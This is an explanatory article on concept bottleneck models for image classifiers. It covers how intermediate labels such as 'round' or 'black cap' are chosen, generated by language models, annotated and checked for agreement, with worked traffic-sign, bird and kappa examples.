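# Choosing Visible Intermediate Labels to Make Image Classifiers Explainable

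## What intermediate labels are and how a classifier uses them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species, traffic sign types or disease grades. Most are neural networks, which developers train on many pictures whose answers they already know. An ordinary network computes its answer directly from the pixels, and nothing in its training makes it first identify properties that a person would recognise.

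An intermediate label is a named property of an image, such as "round" or "striped breast", that people annotate in the training images and that the network has to predict before it predicts the final class. Much of the literature calls these labels "concepts" or "attributes". A classifier that predicts the final class from its predicted labels alone is a concept bottleneck model, a name that comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020).

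Such a model has two parts. A label detector, written g, turns the image x into a list of label scores. A class predictor, written f, turns the scores into the final class:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats mark predictions, while c and y are the true labels and the true class. The only information f receives about the image is ĉ, so two images with identical label scores must get the same predicted class, however different they look.

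The detector is usually a large, opaque network, while the class predictor is usually small. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models and found that the most popular class predictor by far is a linear layer, which multiplies each label score by a weight and adds up the results. The explanation therefore covers only the second half of the decision. A person can see which labels the detector output and how they added up to the class, but not how the detector got from pixels to "round".

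### A worked example with traffic signs

Traffic signs suit the method because their designers built them from a few visible properties. Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, describe the German sign "Prohibited for all vehicles" by two labels, "Shape circle" and "Color red". One of the two standard danger warning signs is an equilateral triangle with a red border, according to UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), a United Nations text on road signs. Three labels are then enough to tell these two types apart: round, triangular and red. Take a linear class predictor with these weights, invented for the example:

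prohibition score = 2 × round − 2 × triangular + red

warning score = −2 × round + 2 × triangular + red

Suppose a camera photographs a prohibition sign at a bad angle, and the detector outputs 0.3 for round, 0.7 for triangular and 1 for red. The prohibition score is 0.6 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.2, and the warning score is −0.6 + 1.4 + 1 = 1.8. The classifier picks the class with the higher score, so it wrongly labels the sign as a warning.

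Anyone who compares the picture with the label scores can see the mistake, because the sign is round and the detector reported a triangle. If the person sets round to 1 and triangular to 0, the class predictor recomputes the class scores as 3 and −1, and the answer becomes "prohibition". Replacing a wrong label in this way is a correction, which most papers call an intervention. In this example, correcting only the round label would be enough, since setting round to 1 and leaving triangular at 0.7 gives class scores of 1.6 and 0.4.

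Subtracting the warning score from the prohibition score leaves 4 × (round − triangular). Red cancels out, so it doesn't help choose between these two classes and is useful only if the list of classes also includes signs without red. More seriously, the three labels can't identify the other standard warning sign in the UNECE text, a yellow square standing on one corner with a black or dark blue border. This sign is not round, triangular or red, so a perfect detector would output three zeros. Both scores would then be 0, and correcting the labels wouldn't help because all three are already right.

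Correcting an intermediate label changes a number inside the model, so the correction can help even if the label does not cause the class. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Inducing swelling would not give a patient arthritis, but if the two occur together often enough, a model can use swelling to predict arthritis, and replacing a wrong swelling score with the true one can improve the prediction.

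### How this differs from explaining a finished classifier

The usual alternative leaves the classifier alone and explains it after training, most often with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that mattered most. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce one by estimating how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes. Heat maps are easy to add because most of the techniques work on an existing network with no change to its design or training, and nobody has to annotate anything.

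For the misread sign, though, a heat map would probably highlight the border, which matters whether the network treats it as a circle or as a triangle. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the same problem with birds, where a bright patch on the map may stand for "bird beak" or just for "bright area". It also cites a test in which many methods produced similar maps even after researchers had randomised the network's weights, which is evidence against the idea that the maps show what the network learned. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found something similar on images of defective wafers. For one network, Grad-CAM highlighted a blob in a lower corner for most types of defect and did not trace the defect. This was only one industrial task, but it is the kind for which people want explanations.

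Another option is to look for the labels inside a network that has already been trained. Researchers train a probe, a small linear model that predicts a label such as "bone spur" from the network's internal activity. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays and on birds, and compared the probes with bottleneck models, which are trained on the labels from the start. On birds, the probes got 9% of labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On knees, the average label error was 0.68 against 0.53. Even where a probe predicts a label well, it is unclear how to change that one label inside the network to see whether the predicted class changes.

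Karimi and colleagues chose a third design, in which the network predicts the class and the labels in parallel. The system raises an alarm when the two disagree, for example when the class is "Prohibited for all vehicles" but the label "Shape circle" is missing. They chose this design because of a fair objection to the bottleneck, where a wrong label leads to a wrong class that matches it. The misread sign above was labeled "triangular" and classified as "warning", which are consistent, so it would not have raised an alarm. The drawback of the parallel design is that correcting the predicted labels doesn't change the class, because the class doesn't depend on them. The bottleneck makes more sense where a person will be there to look at the labels.

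### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per label and adding a training penalty for each unit that differs from its annotated label. Every training image therefore needs both its class and its labels, but the trained model can classify images that have neither.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. This kind of classifier has a class loss for the final answer and a label loss for each intermediate label. The three training methods differ in how they combine these losses.

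Independent training fits the two parts separately. The detector learns to predict the true labels from images, and the class predictor learns to predict the class from the true labels. The class predictor is therefore not exposed to the detector's mistakes until the model is in use.

Sequential training fits the detector in the same way, then freezes it and trains the class predictor on the detector's output scores. If the detector tends to give muddy round signs only 0.4 for "round", the class predictor can learn weights that compensate for the low scores.

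Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising the sum over all training images of

class loss + λ × (sum of the label losses)

The number λ sets how much the label losses count toward the total loss. Say an image has a class loss of 0.5 and three label losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 1 the total is 1.1, and more than half of it comes from the labels. With λ = 0.01 the total is 0.506, and label errors have almost no effect on training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with intermediate units that are named after the labels but not trained to predict them. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

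Joint training gives the model the most freedom to reach a good final answer. That freedom also lets the label scores carry information about the class that the label names do not express, a fault known as leakage. Independent training is the most restrictive. Knab and colleagues found no dominant method in the literature.

### From attributes to concept bottlenecks

Several groups built recognition systems on describable properties in 2009, before the idea had its current name, and mostly for reasons other than explanation. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. A system that has learned properties such as colour and shape from other images can look for a new animal using only a written description in those terms. They assembled over 30,000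 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attributes. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 detectors for traits such as hair colour and age, then used a final classifier to decide from the trait scores whether two photographs showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard test by about 24% relative to the best earlier method.

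Neural networks trained to predict the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and many people concluded that describable labels made classifiers less accurate. Koh and colleagues revisited that conclusion in 2020 by putting the bottleneck inside the same kind of network.

One task was grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The final class was a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the intermediate labels were ten features that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other task was naming the species in bird photographs, with 112 intermediate labels for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the errors on images not used in training. The knee figures are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance from the true grade.

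| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the labels did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The knee task is close to a best case because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. On the bird images, every bottleneck model lost accuracy, from 2.4 percentage points for the joint model to almost 7 for the sequential one.

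Koh and colleagues then simulated corrections by replacing predicted labels with the annotated ones. Correcting two labels per X-ray reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten labels replaced, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its class predictor had been trained on true labels. A joint model trained with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the annotated labels, because its label scores no longer matched what the labels' names meant.

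The bird results were less consistent. The independent and sequential models improved substantially, but only after several groups of labels were corrected (all the wing colours, for example, count as one group). The joint model did not benefit, although it predicted the labels as accurately as the others, with about 3% wrong. Good label accuracy therefore does not guarantee that corrections will help. The joint model may have failed to benefit partly because its class predictor used raw scores with no fixed maximum or minimum. A correction could not set a label to 1 or 0, so the researchers used the 95th or 5th percentile of the scores seen in training. When they retrained the model to pass on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. All these corrections came from the dataset's own annotations, not from radiologists or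 birdwatchers using the model, who could make mistakes.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the labels protect a classifier against irrelevant cues. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of place in training and reshuffling the pairs for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Many species share a label such as "black wing", so the detector for that label was trained on many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any one of them. An error rate near 50% is still very high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of labels to help in this way.

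### The bird dataset

The photographs came from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has since become the standard test set of this field. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr. They took their vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most describe the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, annotated every image. Five workers per image also marked the position of 15 body parts, and the researchers took the median as the true position.

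Koh and colleagues cleaned up the 312 attributes before using them. A single worker with no special knowledge of birds had supplied each annotation, and workers disagreed over similar terms, such as whether a belly was red or rufous. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were annotated with "black wings", they gave that label to every crow picture. Labels copied to a whole class in this way are called class-level labels. They then dropped every attribute that remained in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also assigns the same plumage to males and females of a species, and a belly colour to birds whose bellies are hidden in the picture.

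Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that the dataset's test images may overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks are first trained. The bird models of Koh and colleagues started from such a network, so their error rates may be misleadingly low, though the overlap would also favour the ordinary network.

### Choosing labels and detecting them

Going from 312 attributes to 112 changed the list of labels, which is a separate issue from whether a network can find a black wing in a photograph. Papers often conflate the two issues. Knab and colleagues call the first "semantics" (which labels to use and what they mean) and the second "grounding" (how the model connects each label to patterns in the image).

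Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, ran into both problems with one set of 64 attributes for everyday objects and animals. First, the list was too weak. Even with the true attributes, a simple classifier could separate the classes with only 74% accuracy, partly because a cat and a dog can share every attribute on the list. A better detector cannot fix that. Second, a detector could learn the wrong feature. Wheels in the training pictures nearly always came with metal, so a "wheel" detector could score well by finding metal and then fail on a wooden carriage. The label "wheel" was good, so the researchers changed the training. They selected the image features that distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without them, since metal does not help tell those apart, and did the same within other classes. On new images, the correlation between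 the "wheel" and "metallic" predictions fell from 0.56 to 0.28, compared with a true correlation of 0.17.

Methods that don't use human annotation still have to answer both questions. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes the development from the attribute systems of 2009, which needed annotations for each image, to recent bottleneck models built on vision-language models such as CLIP, which can detect whether a described property appears in an image. A language model can now generate the list of labels, and a vision-language model can score each image against it. Knab and colleagues say that this may only replace one demanding assumption, that annotations exist, with another, that the pretrained model detects the labels properly. Some methods instead find recurring patterns in the images first and name them afterwards.

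Several criteria guide the choice of labels, and they often conflict. A label should be observable, so that a person can judge it from the image alone. Some knee features in the arthritis data had fractional grades such as 1.2, which recorded change over time. Nobody could judge the fractions from a single X-ray, so Koh and colleagues cut them off. A label should also be easy to annotate, which means that the cost is tolerable and annotators agree on the answer. For faces, where traits such as hair colour are easier to label than cartilage, Kumar and colleagues gathered over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000, keeping only those on which three workers agreed.

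Together, the labels must provide enough information to make the decision, and the three traffic-sign labels no longer did once the yellow square appeared. A longer list can help, but a person has to be able to read it, and rare labels can reduce accuracy. The knee data originally had 18 features besides the grade, and Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, partly because including them made the grades less accurate. When a label has a definite place in the image, such as a wheel or a belly, someone can check whether the detector used the right region. Some labels also have a natural order. For example, a round shape and a red border make a sign a prohibition, and the picture of two cars inside it then narrows the meaning to "no passing".

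## Drawing up a list of properties people can see

Before anyone can annotate images, someone has to write the list of labels. Candidate labels usually come from people who know the subject, from a language model that describes each class, or from patterns that a trained network already responds to.

### Experts and their checklists

In some fields, people already identify things using a checklist of visible features. CUB's attributes came from such a tool, and Wah and colleagues describe them all as visual. jayelm (2019) posted the attributes' wording on GitHub. The options for bill shape include dagger, needle, cone, spatulate, "hooked seabird", "all-purpose" and "specialized". Wing colours include olive, rufous and iridescent.

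The makers of such a tool chose its features to help people tell birds apart by eye, so they are close to what a classifier needs. The list still assumes some knowledge. Many people don't know that rufous is a reddish brown, and "specialized" doesn't describe a shape.

Where no checklist exists, researchers can ask ordinary people. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *TCNL*, asked 79 people to define the important properties for two tasks. They settled on bed, sofa, shelf and seat for telling bedrooms, living rooms, shops and theatres apart, and on head, torso, leg and shape for telling mammals apart. The furniture would work as yes-or-no labels, because a theatre, for example, has no bed. But the mammals were cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas, which all have heads, so the body parts would not work this way. Wang and Zhu avoided the problem by training the network to extract features from each part.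 To turn "head" into an intermediate label, someone would have to name a property of the head, such as "long muzzle".

### Descriptions from language models

A language model can describe hundreds of classes without an expert's help. One public dataset of such descriptions, *descriptors text davinci 003*, is named after the version of GPT-3 that generated them. Its phrases for the Acadian flycatcher include "white eye ring", "long, narrow bill", "dark tail with white edges" and "small, olive-grey bird".

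In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built a whole classifier, LaBo, this way. They put each class name into five prompts, including one about what the thing looks like, and collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3. A second model cut the sentences into short phrases, and a simple text search removed the class names. An automatic selection step then kept up to 50 phrases per class. CLIP, the vision-language model, scored each image against each phrase, so nobody had to annotate anything.

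### Patterns inside a trained network

Another approach is to find the properties that a trained classifier already uses. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut the images of a class into segments and grouped the segments that the network represented in similar ways. For police vans, the important groups included tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Of the 50 training images the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An expert would probably not have listed "jersey" as a property of basketball, so this method can also expose a shortcut that the classifier has learned.

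Someone has to name the groups. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each group in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, automated the naming. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the classifier's internal activity using units, only a few of which are active for any one image. For each unit, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it strongly and ten that did not, and asked for a name. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the labels that contributed most to the answer included "black mask across eyes", "white wingbars on gray wings" and "dark cap with pale cheek". An earlier method names each unit with the word whose CLIP representation is closest to the pattern the unit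 represents. Its top five labels for the same photograph included "kramer", "flea" and "beige".

Even a sensible name is only a guess about what a unit detects. On skin images, GPT-4.1 named some units after skin tones, probably because it misread the highlighting that marked the relevant region. De Santis and colleagues therefore have GPT-4.1 annotate images for the named property and train a new detector on those annotations, instead of using the units themselves as labels.

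Labels from inside a network seem easier to detect. On birds, the new detectors ranked an image with the label above one without it about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a method that used a language model's list. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different annotation software and De Santis and colleagues tested each on its own labels.

### Four tests before annotation

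Whatever its source, a candidate should pass four tests before anyone pays for annotation.

A person must be able to judge each property from the image alone. "Long, narrow bill" meets this requirement if the bird is in profile. "Small" is doubtful because a photograph without a scale may not show the bird's size. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Another list for the same task included "cancer", which an annotator could judge only by making the diagnosis that the label is supposed to explain.

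Each candidate must name only one property. "Small, olive-grey bird" combines size with colour, so an annotator who sees a large olive-grey bird has no right answer. Separate labels also let a person correct the colour without changing the size.

The wording of each property must leave little to interpretation. Describing a bird's bill as "all-purpose" is too vague without a definition, and so is "bold and vibrant color palette", which GPT-3 generated to describe marigolds.

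Finally, people must have a name for the property. This mainly matters for patterns found inside a network. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed five people the image regions that a bird classifier relied on, for 12 species, and let them group and name the regions. For most species, the participants left roughly 20% to 40% of the regions unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. One common reason was that the region lay on the background or at the edge of the picture. Some names, such as "multiple parts captured", were no use as labels. Others, such as "throat" and "crown", were clear but gave only a place on the bird, which has the same drawback as "head" for mammals.

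Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, made this test part of training. A user looks at what each unit in a layer responds to and keeps the units that match a meaningful concept. The program freezes those units and retrains the others, with a penalty for duplicating what the user has already kept. The process stops when the user finds no more units to keep.

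### Looking for properties that are both useful and nameable

A property that people can name may not help to tell the classes apart, and many of the differences a computer can easily find between classes match nothing that people can describe. In *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) looked for properties that are both discriminative (they separate classes) and nameable. On their poster, they rate hand-written lists and lists mined from the web as nameable but "maybe not" discriminative.

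Their program represents each image as a point x, whose coordinates summarise its colours or its layout. A candidate property is a flat boundary through these points, w · x + b = 0, with the images that have the property on one side and the rest on the other. The search runs in a loop:

1. The program classifies the training images using the labels it has so far, and finds a group of classes that it often confuses.
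2. It looks for the boundary that divides the images of those classes with the widest gap. It then assigns each class to the side that holds most of its images, and refits the boundary.
3. It compares w and b with those of boundaries that people have already named. If the new boundary looks too different, the program drops it without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, it shows a person a collage of 45 images, ordered from one side of the boundary to the other. The person names what changes from left to right, or rejects the candidate.
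5. If the person gives a name, the property joins the list. The program retrains the classifier and starts again.

Step 3 depends on nameable boundaries resembling one another. Parikh and Grauman tested this on eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight animals. They showed every possible candidate to 20 online workers, who named it and rated how obvious it was on a scale of 1 to 4. A candidate counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. The program predicted nameability better than chance for both sets of images, whether it used colour or layout.

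The workers gave names such as "spotted", "green" and "congested". They could not name one split, which put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. For the same number of questions, the full procedure collected more named properties than a version without step 3. On the animals, classification was also more accurate with its labels than with the same number drawn at random from a list by cognitive scientists. On the scenes, the hand-written list did better when the program used layout features, which other researchers had designed to capture the properties on that list.

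This was a small test, with eight classes at a time and stored answers instead of a live user. The workers' words also included "lonely", "sad", "unfriendly" and "endangered". Nobody can see from a photograph that a species is endangered, so a candidate property still has to pass the other tests even if people can name it.

### Language-model lists with invisible properties

LaBo's labels often fail the most basic test, that a person can judge them from the image. For the Arctic tern, one of the three labels with the highest weights was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". For the Barberton daisy, the three were the city it is named after, its family and its scientific name. GPT-3 got the scientific name wrong and gave the dandelion's instead. Yang and colleagues print 12 labels for four randomly chosen flowers, and half are non-visual facts like these. They acknowledge that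 GPT-3's knowledge of the flowers is largely non-visual.

The system doesn't filter these phrases out, because CLIP returns a score for any phrase and any image. The selection step favours phrases that score high for only a few classes. The phrase about Greenland helps the classifier if it matches photographs of Arctic terns better than photographs of other birds, perhaps because of the sea in the background. But a person looking at the photograph can't tell whether the score is right, so they can't correct it.

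Yang and colleagues also had online workers check 100 of the highest-weighted phrases in each dataset. On average, the workers marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. These rates are much lower than the flower examples suggest. But when the workers looked at the ten images CLIP scored highest for a phrase, they thought on average that the phrase fitted only 14% of them. Tiny, blurry images in some of the datasets lowered that figure.

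### Asking for one visible feature at a time

A more careful prompt can prevent some of this. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ask the language model GPT-4o for visual features that distinguish a class from others of its kind, for example a cardinal from other birds. Each answer must be a noun phrase whose noun names "a single visually observable aspect". The prompt forbids the class name and vague words such as "distinctive".

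The prompt also includes an instruction to use rich and specific modifiers, which can conflict with the requirement that each label cover a single aspect. For example, one label in De Santis and colleagues' list for skin lesions describes blotches that are atypical, irregular and dark brown to black, with asymmetric borders and varied pigmentation. An annotator would have to judge at least four things at once.

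Jiang and colleagues refine their list of labels over more than one round. They train a classifier on a few images per class and look at which labels raise the score of which class. The program deletes a label if it supports no class or has nearly the same effect as another label. If a class then has no supporting label left, GPT-4o gets the original prompt again. If classes share exactly the same set of supporting labels, it gets a second prompt, which names those classes together and asks for features that distinguish between them. Both prompts list features to avoid, so that GPT-4o does not repeat itself.

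On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes, the confused pairs included cat and dog, automobile and truck, and bird and airplane. The process ended with nine labels after four rounds. Like Parikh and Grauman's program, it concentrates on the classes that the current labels can't separate. But Parikh and Grauman start with a visual difference and ask a person to name it. Jiang and colleagues start with a name and check whether the classifier can use it, without having a person check whether the label is visible.

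GPT-4o also checks each pairing of a label with a class, and if it judges the two unrelated, the program stops the label from counting in the class's favour. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, this check barely changed the accuracy (89.5% with it and 89.6% without) but raised the interpretability score from 36% to 82%. Another language model, GPT-4-turbo, produced that score by answering multiple-choice questions about whether the labels were true of the class and could identify it. Some of the gain was to be expected, because one GPT model had removed the pairings it judged false before another graded the rest.

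### Rewriting weak candidates

A usable label needs a definition, an example of each answer and a rule for images that don't show enough to choose an answer. The table shows three phrases from LaBo, each with a replacement label that an annotator could apply. The replacement labels and their definitions are illustrative.

| | Arctic tern | White pelican | Marigold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" | "bill is huge and yellow" | "bold and vibrant color palette" |
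| Problem | Not visible in a photograph | Two properties, and no limit for "huge" | People can disagree about what is bold |
| New label | Black cap | Bill longer than head | Orange petals |
| Definition | Black feathers cover the top of the head from the bill to the nape | The bill, from base to tip, is longer than the rest of the head | Orange covers more than half of the visible petal area |
| Present | A tern in profile with black from bill to nape | A pelican in profile | An orange flower with a thin red edge on each petal |
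| Absent | A tern with a white forehead and black only behind the eye | A sparrow in profile | A yellow flower with orange only near the centre |
| Cannot tell | The top of the head is hidden, out of frame or in deep shadow | The bird faces the camera, or something hides the tip of the bill | The photograph is black and white or has a strong colour cast |

The pelican phrase becomes two labels so that "yellow bill" has its own entry. The Arctic tern's breeding range has no visible equivalent, so the table replaces it with the bird's black cap, which GPT-3 had also mentioned. Other terns have black caps too, so the new label distinguishes the Arctic tern less well than a true statement about its range would.

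Annotators should record "cannot tell" separately from "absent". If they mark a pelican that faces the camera as lacking a long bill, the detector learns from a false example. De Santis and colleagues handle gaps in the annotation by recording each label as present, absent or not annotated, and leaving the last group out of the label loss. The same method would work for "cannot tell" labels.

### Does the wording matter?

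Researchers have repeatedly found that labels made of random words can classify images about as well as sensible ones. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues with this result, and Jiang and colleagues got high accuracy from 512 random words. These findings may make the effort of drawing up a list seem pointless.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a vision-language model describes an image by two numbers, a and b, and its scores for two irrelevant words happen to be

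pizza = a + b

ladder = a − b

Suppose also that the best way to recognise some class is to compute 3a − b. A linear class predictor given only the word scores can compute pizza + 2 × ladder, which equals 3a − b. It therefore recognises the class equally well, although neither word has anything to do with the class. This also works for longer descriptions, as long as there are at least as many words as numbers and no word's score is a combination of the others. The version of CLIP that Jiang and colleagues used describes an image by 512 numbers, so 512 random words can be enough. LaBo's list for the 200 bird species had 10,000 phrases.

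Accuracy is the wrong measure for a list of labels, because people read the labels to understand and correct a decision, and they can't do either with a label like "pizza". High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the words on a list are good.

De Santis and colleagues tested whether sensible words can also improve accuracy. They replaced every label for the bird photographs with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", used software to annotate the images for these phrases, and retrained the classifiers. To limit the arithmetic trick, they restricted how many labels could contribute substantially to a class score. They measured this by counting labels, from the largest contribution down, until they accounted for 95% of the score.

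The results depended on how the software annotated the images. One existing method looks for a label only in images of the class for which a language model proposed it. With this method, classifiers using random phrases were almost as accurate as an ordinary network, even when one or two labels explained each score. If "bird pizza" can be marked present only in pictures of one species, it works as another name for that species. When the researchers had the software check for every label in images of all classes, accuracy fell sharply for both real and random labels, though real labels did slightly better when few labels counted toward each score.

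With De Santis and colleagues' own method, real labels did clearly better than random phrases when three to five labels explained a score. At ten or more, the advantage largely disappeared. Random phrases still did far better than guessing, perhaps because the software applied even "bird pizza" to images that had something in common. Anyone with a new list can run the same comparison, using the same number of random phrases as real labels and the same limit on how many may count toward a score. If accuracy does not fall with the random phrases, it does not depend on what the labels mean.

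## Measuring how easily and reliably labels can be annotated

A clearly defined label can still be hard to apply to real photographs. "Bill longer than head" is easy to understand, but if a third of the birds face the camera, annotators will waste a lot of time on images they can't judge. The cheapest way to find such problems is a pilot in which several people label the same small set of images before anyone pays to label the rest.

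### Running a pilot

Suppose there are 20 candidate labels. Three people independently judge 100 images for all 20 labels, answering "present", "absent" or "cannot tell". That makes 6,000 judgments, or a little over three hours of work at two seconds each. For each label, the organiser then calculates the typical time per judgment, the share of "cannot tell" answers and how often the annotators agreed.

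The images should resemble those the classifier will receive, including blurry ones. If a label applies to 2% of images, though, a random sample of 100 will contain only about two examples, which is too few to measure how well annotators agree on that label. Adding images that probably show the rare labels and analysing them separately helps, because the share of positive examples affects the agreement statistics.

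A label with a high "cannot tell" rate may still be worth keeping, since a property that is visible in half the images can be useful in that half. But the detector will output a score for every image, including those where the property is hidden, and nobody looking at such an image can check or correct the score.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of images on which two annotators gave the same answer. It is misleading for rare properties, because two people who almost always answer "absent" will agree most of the time whether or not they have understood the label. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

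κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own rates of "present" and "absent" but answered at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The table works out κ for two invented labels. In each case two annotators, A and B, judged 100 images and agreed on 80.

| | Common label | Rare label |
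|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 40 | 2 |
| Both say absent | 40 | 78 |
| Only A says present | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says present | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement pₒ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each annotator's share of "present" | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.12² + 0.88² ≈ 0.789 |
| κ | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 | 0.011 / 0.211 ≈ 0.05 |

For the rare label, the two annotators each marked 12 images as showing the property, but only 2 images were in both sets. If they had each picked 12 of the 100 images at random, they would have overlapped on 1.4 images on average. A detector trained on either annotator's answers would have almost nothing consistent to learn.

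Kappa is unstable when there are few positive examples. If the same two annotators had overlapped on five of their 12 images instead of two, κ would have been 0.34. Because this change comes from only three images, there is good reason to add more positive examples before dropping a rare label.

The simplest way to handle "cannot tell" answers is to compute κ only on images where both annotators gave a definite answer, and to report the "cannot tell" rate alongside it. With three annotators, the organiser can compute κ for each pair and take the average.

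There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable κ. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They cite a count of 22 published agreement measures and say it is usually unclear which to use or what threshold to set. Within a single pilot, κ is still useful for ranking the candidate labels and finding those that need work.

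### Finding out why people disagree

The organiser can't tell from a low κ what went wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, which need different remedies. The bird examples in the table are illustrative.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions | Someone clicks "absent" out of fatigue | Retrain annotators, give feedback or drop some of them |
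| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | The definition doesn't say whether a dark brown cap counts as black | Rewrite the definition or change the list of answers |
| Impossibility: the image leaves the answer open | A branch hides the belly | Process the image again or leave it out |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on personal opinion | One person finds a pattern "bold" and another doesn't | Rewrite the definition or change the list of answers |
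| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator answered | A chatbot answers a question about what people can see | Drop those annotators |

The "cannot tell" button identifies many of the images that are impossible to label. Showing annotators some of the same images again a week later helps separate ambiguity from carelessness. An annotator who repeats their own answers but disagrees with a colleague is probably applying a different definition, while one who contradicts themselves is guessing or tired. Researchers rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 language-technology papers, of which 56 reported one.

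Misdiagnosing the cause of low agreement can also be unfair to annotators. In a study that Harvey and colleagues describe, managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although widespread disagreement usually means that the instructions were unclear or the images were impossible to label.

Annotators can agree and all be wrong. If three beginners all mistake a shadow on the crown for a black cap, κ will still be high. Having an expert label part of the pilot is a cheap way to catch such errors.

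### What it costs to label every image

Once the pilot has produced a time per judgment, the full cost is simple arithmetic. For CUB's 11,788 images and the usual list of 112 labels, judging every label in every image takes

11,788 × 112 = 1,320,256 judgments.

Answering about 1.3 million questions at an assumed two seconds each would take about 733 hours, or 2,200 hours if three people answer every question. Shorter lists of labels take proportionally less time. Menus also save time. With one menu for each of CUB's 28 attribute groups, an annotator answers about 330,000 questions instead of 1.3 million, though each takes longer.

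Class-level labels take far less time to annotate. Someone who fills in one row per species makes 200 × 112 = 22,400 judgments, which takes about 12 hours at two seconds each. Even if an expert needs 30 seconds to look up each entry in a field guide, the total is 187 hours. Koh and colleagues did not save this time, because they needed image-level annotations to take a vote within each species.

### What class-level labels lose

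Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the class-level labels with the original annotation of each image and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–label pairs. Agreement rose to just 84% when the researchers used only the annotations that CUB's annotators had rated most certain, about 55% of the total, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

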